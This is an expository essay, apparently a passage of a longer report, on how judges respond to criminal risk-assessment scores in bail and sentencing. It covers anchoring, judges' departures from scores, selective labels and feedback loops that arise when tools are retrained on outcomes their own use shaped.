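In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a written case and randomly varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included a risk assessment. Without the assessment, judges were less likely to choose incarceration for the poorer defendant than for the affluent one. Including it raised the likelihood of incarceration for the poorer defendant and lowered it for the affluent one, so that the poorer defendant became more likely to be incarcerated.

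One possible explanation is that the assessment shifted judges' attention from mainly blame to risk, so they saw poverty as a sign that the defendant would offend again rather than as a reason for leniency. Some tools already include work and income in the score, so a judge who then raises her own estimate of the risk because the defendant is poor counts the same fact twice.

This experiment is more relevant to sentencing than the other two because its participants were judges. But they decided an imaginary case on paper, and their decisions had no consequences for anyone. The result shows that a score can affect rich and poor defendants differently, though the effect in court may be much larger or smaller.

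### Why judges might rely on a score too much

Judges could trust risk scores too much because of anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls a later estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals rolled a pair of loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled high numbers chose longer sentences than those who rolled low ones. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) found that in real Maryland cases where officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence on the guidelines worksheet, judges' sentences partly followed the mistake.

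Neither study involved a risk score. In Virginia, the cover sheet showed judges a ticked or empty box instead of a number, so the jump in sentences at the cutoff is poor evidence of anchoring. The Dutch probation software seems more likely to cause anchoring, because it displayed OxRec's percentage immediately before workers gave their own final assessment. But a worker who moves towards an accurate score may be learning from it rather than anchoring on it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing some judges a real score and others a random number. If both groups moved equally far towards the number they saw, anchoring would be the better explanation.

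Busy judges might also accept a score without checking it. Some Dutch probation workers said that OxRec left them less to think through and justify. In Pennsylvania, however, following the tool creates work. One probation officer there had feared "a flood of cases" and was relieved that it never came. A heavy workload can therefore lead people to trust a tool too much when agreeing with it saves time, and not to use it when agreeing takes longer.

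Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing research does not suggest judges rely too much on risk scores, noting that judges often override recommendations and that the effect of Virginia's form shrank over time. These findings are good evidence that judges do not generally defer to the scores, but they do not show how judges respond when a particular score is wrong. A judge who rejects half of all recommendations may still accept the ones based on someone else's convictions. The high override rates come mostly from studies that did not identify which scores were wrong.

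### Poor understanding and fear of blame

Poor understanding has the most direct evidence of any explanation for why judges don't use risk scores, because Pennsylvania judges' own answers showed it. Not using the scores may also partly cause poor understanding, since a judge who finds the notation unhelpful has little reason to learn what it means. Poor understanding can also lead to too much trust, if a judge mistakes the notation for a high-risk label.

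The effect of fear of blame is harder to test. A judge who worries about public anger if a released offender commits another crime should tend to trust high scores too much and ignore low ones. But a low score can also protect a judge from blame for leniency, as Stevenson and Doleac suggested to explain why sentences for rape fell in Virginia. In that case, the judge may be using the score to justify a decision she already preferred.

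The Utah bail trial fits the second account somewhat better, because the PSA reduced cash bail mainly where it recommended release. Judges may have wanted to release more people and welcomed the support, or they may have concluded from the score that these defendants were safe. Their decisions alone don't show which. A better test would compare how the same judges respond to low scores shortly before and after reappointment or election. If they use scores as cover, low scores should affect their decisions more beforehand, when their jobs are at stake.

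## When judges depart from a score, are they mistaken or pursuing other aims?

A judge who releases a high-scoring 19-year-old may have misjudged the risk. Or she may know something about him that the score doesn't include, or believe that his youth makes him less blameworthy. The court record looks the same in each case, so we can't tell from the override rates in Virginia, Utah and Kentucky which explanation is common. Courts have good reason to discourage mistakes and welcome better information, but whether they should also discourage leniency towards the young depends on who is entitled to decide the purpose of punishment.

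### One decision, several explanations

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). X stands for recorded facts such as age and convictions, U for facts that only the judge sees, and ε for noise, such as tiredness or the defendant's manner in court. When the judge turns a prediction into a decision, she may also consider deterrence or retribution.

Economists usually model this last step as a comparison between the harm a judge expects to prevent and the costs of punishment. In a simple version, she imprisons the defendant if

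p × H > C

where p is her estimate of the chance that he will offend if she doesn't, H is the harm of an offence, and C is everything that counts against prison, including any injustice in punishing him more than he deserves. The table applies this rule to the 19-year-old, whose score implies a 40% risk. The values are invented, and H is 100 throughout.

| Judge | Estimated risk (p) | Expected harm (p × H) | Costs of prison (C) | Decision |
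|---|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts the score | 40% | 40 | 30 | Prison |
| B accepts the score but thinks youth lessens blame | 40% | 40 | 50 | Release |
| C wrongly thinks the risk is lower | 25% | 25 | 30 | Release |
| D knows he has just started a supervised apprenticeship, which really does lower the risk | 25% | 25 | 30 | Release |

Judges A and B have identical beliefs about the defendant but decide differently. Judges B, C and D make the same decision for different reasons.

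A researcher can use reoffending records to distinguish only some of these explanations. If B, C and D each released 100 defendants like this one, about 40 of B's and 40 of C's would reoffend, but only about 25 of D's. The researcher could tell that D had useful private information, but not that B was acting on values while C was making an error.

### The New York simulation

The best-known evidence for error is a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a boosted-trees model on cases from 2008 to 2013, using only facts available to the judge at the hearing and leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. They then simulated detaining the people it ranked as riskiest. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* that, in this simulation, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or jailing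 could fall by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Racial disparities would also fall.

The simulation mainly concerns whether defendants miss court, so "crime" is a loose word here. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that judges in New York City base release decisions on the likelihood of that outcome.

Any such simulation has to deal with selective labels, because researchers can't see whether detained defendants would have missed court. One solution uses the defendants whom lenient judges release. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 while a strict one releases 80. The model picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, which leaves 80. Researchers know how all 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them, and can compare them with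 the strict judge's 80. If the model's group misses court less often, the strict judge detained the wrong people.

A judge who departs from a risk score may have aims other than preventing the outcome it predicts, such as missed court dates or reoffending. Suppose a judge is sentencing 100 young defendants with a 40% risk of reoffending and 100 older ones with a 30% risk, and there is room in prison for 100. If she followed the scores, she would imprison the young group, and 30 of the older people would reoffend. If she considers the young less blameworthy and imprisons the older group instead, 40 of the young people will reoffend. In a simulation, the 10 extra reoffenders would count as the result of her poor predictions, even if she knew both percentages exactly.

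This objection is much stronger for sentencing than for New York bail, where the law told judges to consider only flight risk. The fall in racial disparities also makes it unlikely that bail judges were giving up accuracy for racial equality.

### A test that allows for values

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which a researcher can detect mistakes without knowing exactly what a judge values or knows. For example, suppose a bail judge accurately estimates each defendant's risk of missing court and detains everyone whose risk is above 30%. However much private information she has, the people she releases must have an average risk of 30% or less, and those she detains must average 30% or more. This must also hold within every group to which she applies that threshold.

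Suppose that the people the judge releases with several past missed court dates miss court again 35% of the time, while those she detains with no missed dates would have missed court at most 25% of the time. No single risk threshold for detention is consistent with both figures. She could have reduced missed court dates without detaining more people by detaining some of the first group and releasing the same number from the second, so she must have misjudged the risk.

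The test needs two main assumptions. The first is that some facts about a defendant affect the judge's prediction but not her values. A researcher can allow for the possibility that she is more lenient with young people by comparing defendants of the same age, but must then assume that she applies one threshold to everyone of that age. If she deliberately applies a different threshold to people who have missed court dates, researchers using the test will mistake her values for an error. The second assumption concerns how the people she detained would have behaved if released, which nobody observed. Researchers can estimate an upper limit for their risk from similar defendants who were randomly assigned to more lenient judges.

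Rambachan applied the test to New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share may be higher, because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. The estimate is good evidence that some departures are errors. But the decisions of the other judges, possibly a large majority, are consistent with accurate predictions and their own values.

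### Which departures improve on the tool?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined judges' departures from a score they were shown, using 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Judges departed from 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. The researchers measured misconduct, which they defined as a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended.

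Some judges depart from a tool simply because they want to detain more or fewer people than its designers did. To remove this difference in values, Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed. If a judge released 85% of her defendants, they compared the misconduct rate of those people with that of the 85% whom the tool scored lowest:

effect of departures = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

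A strict judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does gets a result of zero. A positive result means her departures from the tool's ranking made her choice of defendants worse.

The 85% of defendants whom the tool would release include some whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. Among defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, which was a short extrapolation because many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants. The method works because judges were assigned almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place.

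The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Departures raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing people at random, although the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from roughly 41% to 97%.

The tool itself was only a little better than chance, which makes the comparison with chance less damning. The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% if courts released everyone and 13.8% if they released only the people the tool recommended. Among those whom judges actually released, it was 15.9%. Angelova and colleagues point out that courts could therefore have lowered the misconduct rate by releasing everyone. But that rate is per released person, and the number of people who missed court or had a new arrest would have risen from about 13 to about 15 in every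 100 cases.

The law in this city forbids bail judges to consider anything except the risk of misconduct, but they may have had other aims anyway. Angelova and colleagues checked several, and found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so a concern for racial fairness probably does not explain the poor results.

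Money bail may explain some of the apparent prediction errors. The researchers counted defendants who could not pay as detained, so release sometimes depended on a defendant's savings. Risky defendants who had money could go home while safer ones who could not pay stayed in jail.

### Private information that helps and misleads

The better judges departed from the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Angelova and colleagues infer that the two groups differed in how they used information outside the tool, such as the description of the charges, the defendant's address and the notes of the officer who prepared the report. The better judges' choices were more accurate than those of a model trained to imitate them from the recorded facts alone, which suggests that they added something useful. The other judges' choices were less accurate than those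 of a model trained to imitate them in the same way.

The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was only weakly related to risk, and too little weight to warnings in the officer's notes, most of which concerned a threat to the community. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographics such as race. The more accurate judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and more often ordered treatment or counselling. Experience and political affiliation did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the more accurate judges.

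These contrasts are only suggestive. The researchers classed a judge as "high-skill" if the estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, so a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would still have qualified. With 62 judges, the contrasts may also partly reflect chance. But judges who did badly in the first half of the period tended to do badly in the second, so the differences are not all due to chance.

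The 90% figure does not apply to sentencing. Angelova and colleagues say the method is hard to use there because the law lets judges pursue several aims when they sentence.

### Elections and official recommendations

Other aims influence bail judges too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Before the election, these judges probably had more to lose from releasing someone who might offend, which amounts to a temporary rise in H. They are unlikely to have revised their view of defendants for a few weeks and then changed it back.

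A recommendation can also change a decision without changing the judge's prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A judge who wants protection from blame, as some in Virginia may have, could follow a recommendation without learning anything from it.

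### Would the punishment help?

A judge might accept that a defendant is high-risk and still release him because she doubts that detention would change his behaviour. A risk score gives her no help with that question, since it estimates only what will happen if the court does not intervene. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would also take account of what happens if it does. For a choice between release and cash bail, they divide defendants into four groups:

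| Group | New arrest if released? | New arrest if the judge sets bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

The next table shows two invented samples of 100 defendants each. Every defendant has a risk score of 40%, because 40 in each sample would be rearrested if released.

| | Safe | Preventable | Backlash | Hopeless | Arrests if released | Arrests with bail |
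|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 55 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| Sample 2 | 55 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 40 | 40 |

If each new arrest counts as a loss of 1 and each bail order as a loss of 0.2, releasing everyone gives a total loss of 40 in either sample. Setting bail for everyone gives a loss of 20 from the bail orders, plus 15 in sample 1 and 40 in sample 2 from arrests that happen despite bail. The totals are 35 and 60, so the court should set bail only in sample 1. The usual way of acting on a risk score leaves out arrests that happen despite bail, so it would put the loss from setting bail at 20 in both samples and recommend bail for all 200 people.

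The answer also depends on the values. If a bail order counts as a loss of 0.3, the total for sample 1 rises to 45 and release is better. Release is also better if the order counts as a loss of 0.2 and the court adds a penalty of 0.1 for each of the 60 people who would have had no new arrest if released, which brings the total to 41. Imai and colleagues call this penalty "regret".

No one can observe which group a defendant belongs to, because he gets only one of the two decisions. But the calculation above uses only the totals in the last two columns, which researchers can estimate. Imai and colleagues show that these totals are enough as long as the values for each possible outcome add together.

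They applied the method to the Utah bail trial and varied the values. Judges who saw the PSA set cash bail less often, so the more heavily the researchers' formula penalised bail, the better their decisions looked than those made without the PSA. Adding a small amount of regret also favoured the PSA, but larger amounts made less difference because the formula then also penalised releasing people whom bail would have kept out of trouble. For missed court dates, the best policy used bail much less once the formula included some regret and counted dates missed despite bail. The trial data stayed the same throughout, so people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about whether the PSA improved decisions.

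Imai and colleagues offer a framework rather than a working tool, and leave decision-makers to choose the values. Their estimates assume that they had all the information that influenced the judges. That is plausible in Utah, where the researchers obtained the judges' files, but much less plausible at a sentencing hearing. If bail changes the behaviour of as few people as the Dane County trial suggested, the preventable and backlash groups together contain only about one defendant in twenty. The groups could be very different sizes at sentencing, where the alternative to release is prison.

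### Do judges follow rules of their own?

If judges depart from scores because they study each defendant closely, their decisions should be hard to predict from court records. Manchanda and colleagues tested this with 22,361 bail decisions that magistrates in Harris County, Texas, made between 2020 and 2025. For each of 21 magistrates, they looked for a small decision tree that would reproduce the magistrate's decisions. Such a tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases.

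For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85% of decisions. This overstates how predictable the decisions were, because the researchers had first removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of the best trees could predict. If a tree got all of those wrong, its accuracy across all cases would fall from 85% to about 70%. Magistrates also refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would have looked accurate too. Some trees did much better than such a rule. The one for "Judge 4" was right about 92% of the time, and was about as accurate for releases as for refusals.

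The cases that the researchers removed are the most relevant to departures. They read 100 of them and attributed all 100 to noise, meaning errors on forms, records from other counties and details missing from the database. But the records and missing details are private information, which the magistrate could see and the database lacked. In two family assault cases with similar recorded facts, for example, the magistrate released one man without cash bail but refused to do so for the other, who had repeatedly punched his wife and also hit their baby. The violence may have raised the magistrate's estimate of the risk, how much she blamed him, or both. A tool that used only the charge and criminal record would have treated the two men alike.

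Magistrates also followed different rules. Pairs of similar cases got the same result about 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, and about 55% when two different magistrates did. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of defendants at random would agree 71% of the time, so the way the researchers filtered or sampled cases probably affected the 55% figure. The gap between the two figures is better evidence of disagreement than either figure alone.

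Some magistrates differed sharply in how they treated age. The trees for Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite results in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or under. One judge may have thought young people riskier, or the other may have thought them less to blame. The study did not examine what defendants did after release, so it can't show whether either judge was mistaken.

### Whose values should the tool contain?

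Lawyers have long argued about whether to bind judges with rules or guide them with standards, and Manchanda and colleagues see the dispute about risk tools as a version of that debate. Harris County uses both. Its rule, set by a court settlement, is that most people charged with a misdemeanour must be released promptly without a hearing. For the more serious cases it has a standard, under which a magistrate needs "clear and convincing evidence" of a risk of flight or to public safety before requiring secured bail. Magistrates differ in how they apply this standard.

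Supporters of rules say that a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. A published formula treats identical cases the same way, and voters can read it and demand changes. Supporters of standards reply that no formula can anticipate every fact that matters, and that some moral judgements are legitimate only if a person makes them about the individual. Manchanda and colleagues insist that a human must be able to correct a rule when its data are wrong or the case is unusual, but they take no side on whether rules or standards are better in general.

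Research on departures gives some support to both explanations. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied would have done better to follow the tool, but that requiring every judge to follow it would have lost what the best judges added. They conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit every court.

A tool can leave out values only if it gives judges a bare probability. If it adds a label or a recommendation, someone has to choose the cutoff, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe that choice as normative rather than empirical. Virginia's legislature influenced the cutoff through its 25% target. It did not say how much youth should count against a defendant, and judges reduced the effect of the form's age points in their own ways.

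The argument for letting legislatures decide is strongest for questions like that one, which come up in every courtroom and don't depend on the details of the case. A legislature that thought youth lessened blame could keep age in the risk estimate, so that the prediction stayed accurate, and set a higher cutoff for defendants under 21. Judges would still decide how much weight to give details of individual cases, such as the apprenticeship.

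## Does a risk score alter the data on which it is later tested or retrained?

A judge's sentence affects what officials later learn about the defendant. If she imprisons him, nobody finds out how he would have behaved on probation. If she orders strict supervision, officers will catch more of what he does wrong. Analysts who test or retrain a risk score on the resulting records are partly measuring the effects of earlier sentences, some of which the score influenced.

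These feedback loops can make a prediction look more or less accurate than it was. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. Doctors who expect a patient to die may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If a hospital expects a patient to be readmitted, it may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A recidivism score can have either effect, depending on what courts do with it and how officials count reoffending.

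### Four ways a decision changes the record

Imprisonment hides what a person would have done in the community, which causes the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that detention before trial has the same effect. In the nonviolent bail cases that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) examines, judges set bail for 31% of defendants, and 45% of those were eventually released. About 17% of all defendants therefore stayed in jail, with no outcome to observe.

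When someone is sentenced to prison, data on whether they reoffend is more often delayed than missing. If an analyst counts from the day of sentencing, time in prison is counted as time without reoffending, and a high-risk prediction looks too high. Counting from release avoids that error, but prison may by then have changed the person's risk.

A sentence can also affect the record by changing how likely a person is to reoffend. A man who loses his job and home while in prison may be more likely to reoffend than if he had stayed on probation. Treatment in prison, or fear of going back, may make him less likely to reoffend. A high score that leads to prison will therefore look more accurate if prison increases offending and less accurate if prison reduces it.

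A probation officer who sees someone every week will discover more offences and broken conditions than one who sees them every three months. If people with high scores get closer supervision, their scores will look more accurate.

Finally, a conviction or prison term becomes an input to the next score. Suppose two 32-year-old men with no record commit the same theft, and one judge orders three months in jail while another orders probation. Two years later, both men are convicted of another theft, having also had another arrest in the past year. On the invented points scale used earlier to illustrate Virginia's form, each gets 2 points for his age and 2 for the arrest. The man who went to jail gets 2 more for a previous incarceration. His total is 6, one point above the cutoff for an alternative to prison, while the other man qualifies with 4. Because the two behaved identically, the difference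 in their scores comes entirely from their first sentences.

| What the decision does | How a high-risk prediction then looks |
|---|---|
| Hides outcomes | Falser if judges release the safer high scorers, truer if they release the riskier ones |
| Changes later offending | Truer if custody increases offending, falser if it reduces it |
| Increases detection | Truer |
| Adds to the criminal record | The next score rises, and is too high if the person's risk has not risen |

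*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) points out that a changed outcome creates a feedback loop only if someone uses it again, for example to train or validate a model. If a court never refits its checklist, hidden outcomes and closer supervision can distort a validation study but can't change the points the checklist assigns. Changes to a person's criminal record, however, can still change their score under the same formula.

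### More detection without more crime

Suppose half of a group of probationers commit a new offence, and officers detect half of them. Measured recidivism is 25%. If closer supervision raises detection to 70%, measured recidivism rises to 35%, although the probationers' behaviour has not changed.

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people offend at this same rate, but a tool wrongly gives group A a higher score than group B. Officers supervise group A more closely, so 350 people in group A and 250 in group B are recorded as reoffending. If an analyst tests the tool on these records, its AUC will be 0.56, which is better than chance, even though the score contains no information about who offends. If she retrains the tool on them, it will predict reoffending rates of 35% for group A and 25% for group B, which gives officials an apparent reason to keep supervising group A more closely.

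The gap will then stay at 10 percentage points unless supervision changes again. Even if officers detected every offender in group A, its measured rate could not exceed 50%.

A model of predictive policing has a more extreme result. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) imagine a police force that sends an officer to one of two areas each day, based on the crimes recorded there so far. A visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other. If the force records only the crimes the officer finds, it eventually sends the officer only to the second area. Adding crimes that residents report weakens this effect but does not remove it.

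Sentencing differs from this model in two ways. First, in the model, police discover no crimes in an area they don't patrol, but real police can still arrest a probationer who is under light supervision. Second, sending police to an area produces more data about it, but imprisoning someone reduces the data on how he behaves in the community.

Harding, Morenoff and colleagues (2017), in *Short- and long-term effects of imprisonment on future felony convictions*, used the random assignment of cases to judges to compare people sentenced to prison with people sentenced to probation. They covered everyone sentenced for a felony in Michigan between 2003 and 2006, more than 100,000 people, and concluded that returns to prison came mainly from supervision after release. A university summary, the Institute for Social Research's *Minor parole violations behind high rate of reincarceration*, attributes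 most of these returns to breaches of parole conditions (technical violations) rather than new crimes. Another summary from the institute, *Morenoff, Nguyen et al. link prison revolving door to self-perpetuating system processes*, explains that parole was stricter than probation, so officers detected and punished more minor misbehaviour.

A tool that counts any return to prison as a failure would therefore count much of this extra detection as extra risk. A tool that counts only new felony convictions would be less affected. However, the Michigan study compared prison with probation, not high scores with low ones, so it shows that supervision can change the record but not that a risk score caused the change.

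### When judges release the safer high scorers

Retraining can also lower a risk estimate that was correct. Suppose 100 defendants each have a predicted risk of 60%, and 60 of them would reoffend on probation. Half have a steady job to go to, which the tool does not record. Of these 50, 20 would reoffend, compared with 40 of the 50 without a job. Judges hear about the jobs in court, give probation to the people who have them and imprison the rest. Of the 50 people on probation, 20 reoffend, so retraining the tool on their records lowers its estimate to 40%.

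If the cutoff for a high-risk label is 50%, the next 100 defendants with the same recorded facts will not get that label. If the judges trust the new score and release all of them, 60 will reoffend instead of 20. Retraining on these new cases alone would raise the estimate to 60% again, and the cycle could restart. Pooling both sets would give 80 reoffenders among 150 people, or 53%, which is closer to the true rate but still too low.

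*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that the same problem in bail decisions may badly bias predictions of how detained people would have behaved if released.

The bias can also be upward. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the defendants whom bail judges released were slightly riskier than the average defendant, so a tool retrained on them would overestimate the average risk by about 1 percentage point. This error is much smaller than the one in the invented example, although errors for particular kinds of defendant could be larger.

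### Laufer's model of repeated scoring

Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, models a person whom officials classify as high-risk or low-risk many times during his life. Each label affects the chance that the next one will be high:

pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ × i/(i + 1) + Xᵢ₋₁ × 1/(i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the chance of a high-risk label at assessment i, and Xᵢ₋₁ is 1 if the previous label was high and 0 if it was low. Everyone starts with a chance of 50%. One high-risk label raises it to 0.5 × 2/3 + 1/3, or 67%, and one low-risk label lowers it to 33%. Later labels have less effect, and the tenth can move the chance by at most about 8 percentage points.

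The same process can be described as drawing balls from an urn that starts with one blue ball, for a high-risk label, and one red ball, for a low-risk label. Each ball is drawn at random and returned with k more of the same colour. The formula above is the case where k is 1. If k is 0.1, a first high-risk label raises the chance of another only from 50% to 52%, and most people stay fairly close to 50%. If k is 10, it raises the chance to 92%, and people who started out identical mostly end up near 0% or 100%.

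But the average across all these people stays at 50% even as their risks drift apart. Laufer's longer thesis, *Compounding Injustice* (2020), concludes that if one racial group starts with a higher average risk than another, the gap will persist but not grow, and that it will grow if every assessment adds a small bias. With a bias weight of 0.01, the thesis finds that the two groups' risks eventually approach 100% and 0%. That would take far more assessments than anyone is likely to have, but by the tenth, the formula already implies an average gap of about 9 percentage points between groups that both started at 50%.

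Laufer calls the urn results purely theoretical. The model assumes that a high-risk label makes a person riskier and a low-risk label makes him safer, but researchers would need to establish this. The results also depend heavily on k, and the right value for a real court is unknown.

### Retraining on accepted cases

Laufer's model does not retrain the tool. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine repeated retraining when outcomes are visible only for people the model accepts, such as borrowers who get a loan. Earlier researchers had shown that, under certain conditions, retraining on everyone's outcomes leads to a stable solution, meaning a model that best fits the data its own use produces, so further retraining leaves it unchanged. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can end far from that solution,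 even if people's behaviour never changes.

Their proof uses a lender that knows one yes-or-no fact about each applicant. The answer is yes for 10% of applicants, and all applicants would repay. The lender's model has a single weight, ranging from zero to a fixed maximum. If the weight is above zero, only that 10% get loans. They all repay, so retraining on their outcomes pushes the weight to its maximum. If that maximum is 3, the model gives the rejected applicants about a 5% chance of repaying. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, retraining would set the weight to zero and treat all applicants alike.

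This example shows how wrong retraining can go, but it doesn't measure the typical error. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, Valdrighi and colleagues again found that a model trained only on accepted applicants ended further from the stable solution than one trained with their own method, which accounts for the missing outcomes.

Unlike this lender, which never accepts anyone below its cutoff, judges often depart from scores, so analysts can observe how some high scorers behave after release. But judges choose which high scorers to release, as in the example of the defendants with jobs, so those released may differ from those detained.

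A stable solution can still be a poor tool. In the supervision example, predictions of 35% and 25% are stable because they match the records that the supervision policy produces, but they are misleading because both groups offend equally often.

### Does custody increase later offending?

The strength of some feedback loops depends on whether custody changes people's later behavior. Researchers test this by comparing similar defendants who happened to get strict or lenient judges, or who fell on either side of a cutoff in sentencing guidelines.

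Imprisonment after conviction seems to have a small average effect on reoffending. The meta-analysis *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending* finds that custody has no effect compared with sanctions such as probation. In *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism*, Loeffler and Nagin report that many newer and better-designed studies have changed the overall estimate little, but that effects vary between institutions and countries.

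Some individual studies find large effects. *How Does Incarceration Affect Reoffending?* (Rose and Shem-Tov, 2021) uses cutoffs in North Carolina's sentencing guidelines to estimate that a year of incarceration reduces the chance of being incarcerated again by 44% within three years of sentencing, 29% within five years and 21% within eight. If the 44% reduction applied to a group with a 40% risk on probation, about 22% of those sent to prison for a year would be recorded as incarcerated again, and an accurate prediction of their risk on probation would look almost twice as high as it should be.

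In Michigan, by contrast, a prison sentence increased the probability of later imprisonment by 18–19%, according to *Compounding Injustice*. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because North Carolina's figures count from the day of sentencing, so part of the reduction comes from time when people were already locked up. Michigan's increase came largely from parole violations, so it could have occurred without any increase in crime.

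Researchers also disagree about how to use the random assignment of judges. Mueller-Smith (*The Criminal and Labor Market Impacts of Incarceration*, 2015) argues that the usual method can give biased results. The method assumes that a strict judge affects a defendant's future only through incarceration, but that judge may also impose higher fines or longer probation. It also assumes that a judge who is stricter on average than another is at least as strict with every defendant, which is false if she is harsher on drug offences but more lenient on theft.

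After allowing for these problems, Mueller-Smith concluded that longer sentences increase reoffending. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, replies that this has little support elsewhere. It cites a review by Nagin and colleagues that found little convincing evidence of a link between time served and reoffending, though it acknowledges that the review was thirteen years old. In Virginia, the estimate at the risk-score cutoff also provided no evidence that incarceration increased offending.

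The evidence of harm is more consistent for detention before trial. Loeffler and Nagin describe emerging evidence that such detention increases reoffending. *Compounding Injustice* cites research in which detained people had more convictions and less employment, and other studies in which they had more rearrests after the case ended. One reason for the extra convictions is that people in jail have less bargaining power in plea negotiations. Because tools such as the PSA count earlier convictions, detention in one case can raise the defendant's score in the next.

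The thesis also reports new data on 6,215 people sentenced in Philadelphia in cases filed in 2011. Laufer followed their later sentences until two years after their minimum term. Each extra day of the original sentence was associated with 0.129 more days of later prison sentences, after adjusting for offence, criminal record and a reconstructed PSA score. That is about 47 days for each extra year. Among 1,473 people convicted only of the same drug offence, the figure was 0.094 days per extra day.

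These estimates are weaker evidence than the natural experiments. Laufer acknowledges that judges may have known about risk factors missing from the court files, such as juvenile records, and given defendants with those risk factors longer sentences. Philadelphia's judges also did not use an algorithm at sentencing then, so the estimates are not direct evidence about feedback from scores.

### Has anyone measured a complete loop?

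No published study appears to have tracked a sentencing tool through the full sequence of score, decision, recorded outcome and retrained score. Researchers have measured individual steps. Virginia's cutoff shows that a score can change sentences, and Michigan's parole data show that supervision can change returns to prison. Evidence on the effect of repeated retraining comes from models and simulations.

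A rough calculation suggests why a loop would be hard to detect at sentencing:

change in measured recidivism = share of people whose decision the score changes × effect of that decision on measured recidivism

In the 2019 paper on Virginia, losing the recommendation for leniency raised the chance of jail or prison by 6 percentage points. If each changed decision raised measured recidivism by 10 points, as in the supervision example, the overall rate near the cutoff would rise by only 0.6 points. If a probation agency set supervision levels directly from the score, officers would treat nearly everyone on one side of the cutoff differently, and almost all of the 10 points would appear in the data. Strong feedback loops are therefore more likely in probation and parole than in sentencing.

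In many tools, such a feedback loop also has little chance to develop. The PSA uses the same formula everywhere, and the Level of Service questionnaires are scored much as they were in their early versions. Virginia, however, rebuilt its nonviolent form using outcomes for people sentenced from 2015 to 2018, when judges were already receiving scores from the old form. The new weights could therefore reflect some of the old form's influence on judges, but that influence seems to have been slight by then, so any feedback was probably weak. The points for previous incarcerations are a more direct concern, because one judge's decision to incarcerate someone can affect the recommendation a later judge receives for that person.

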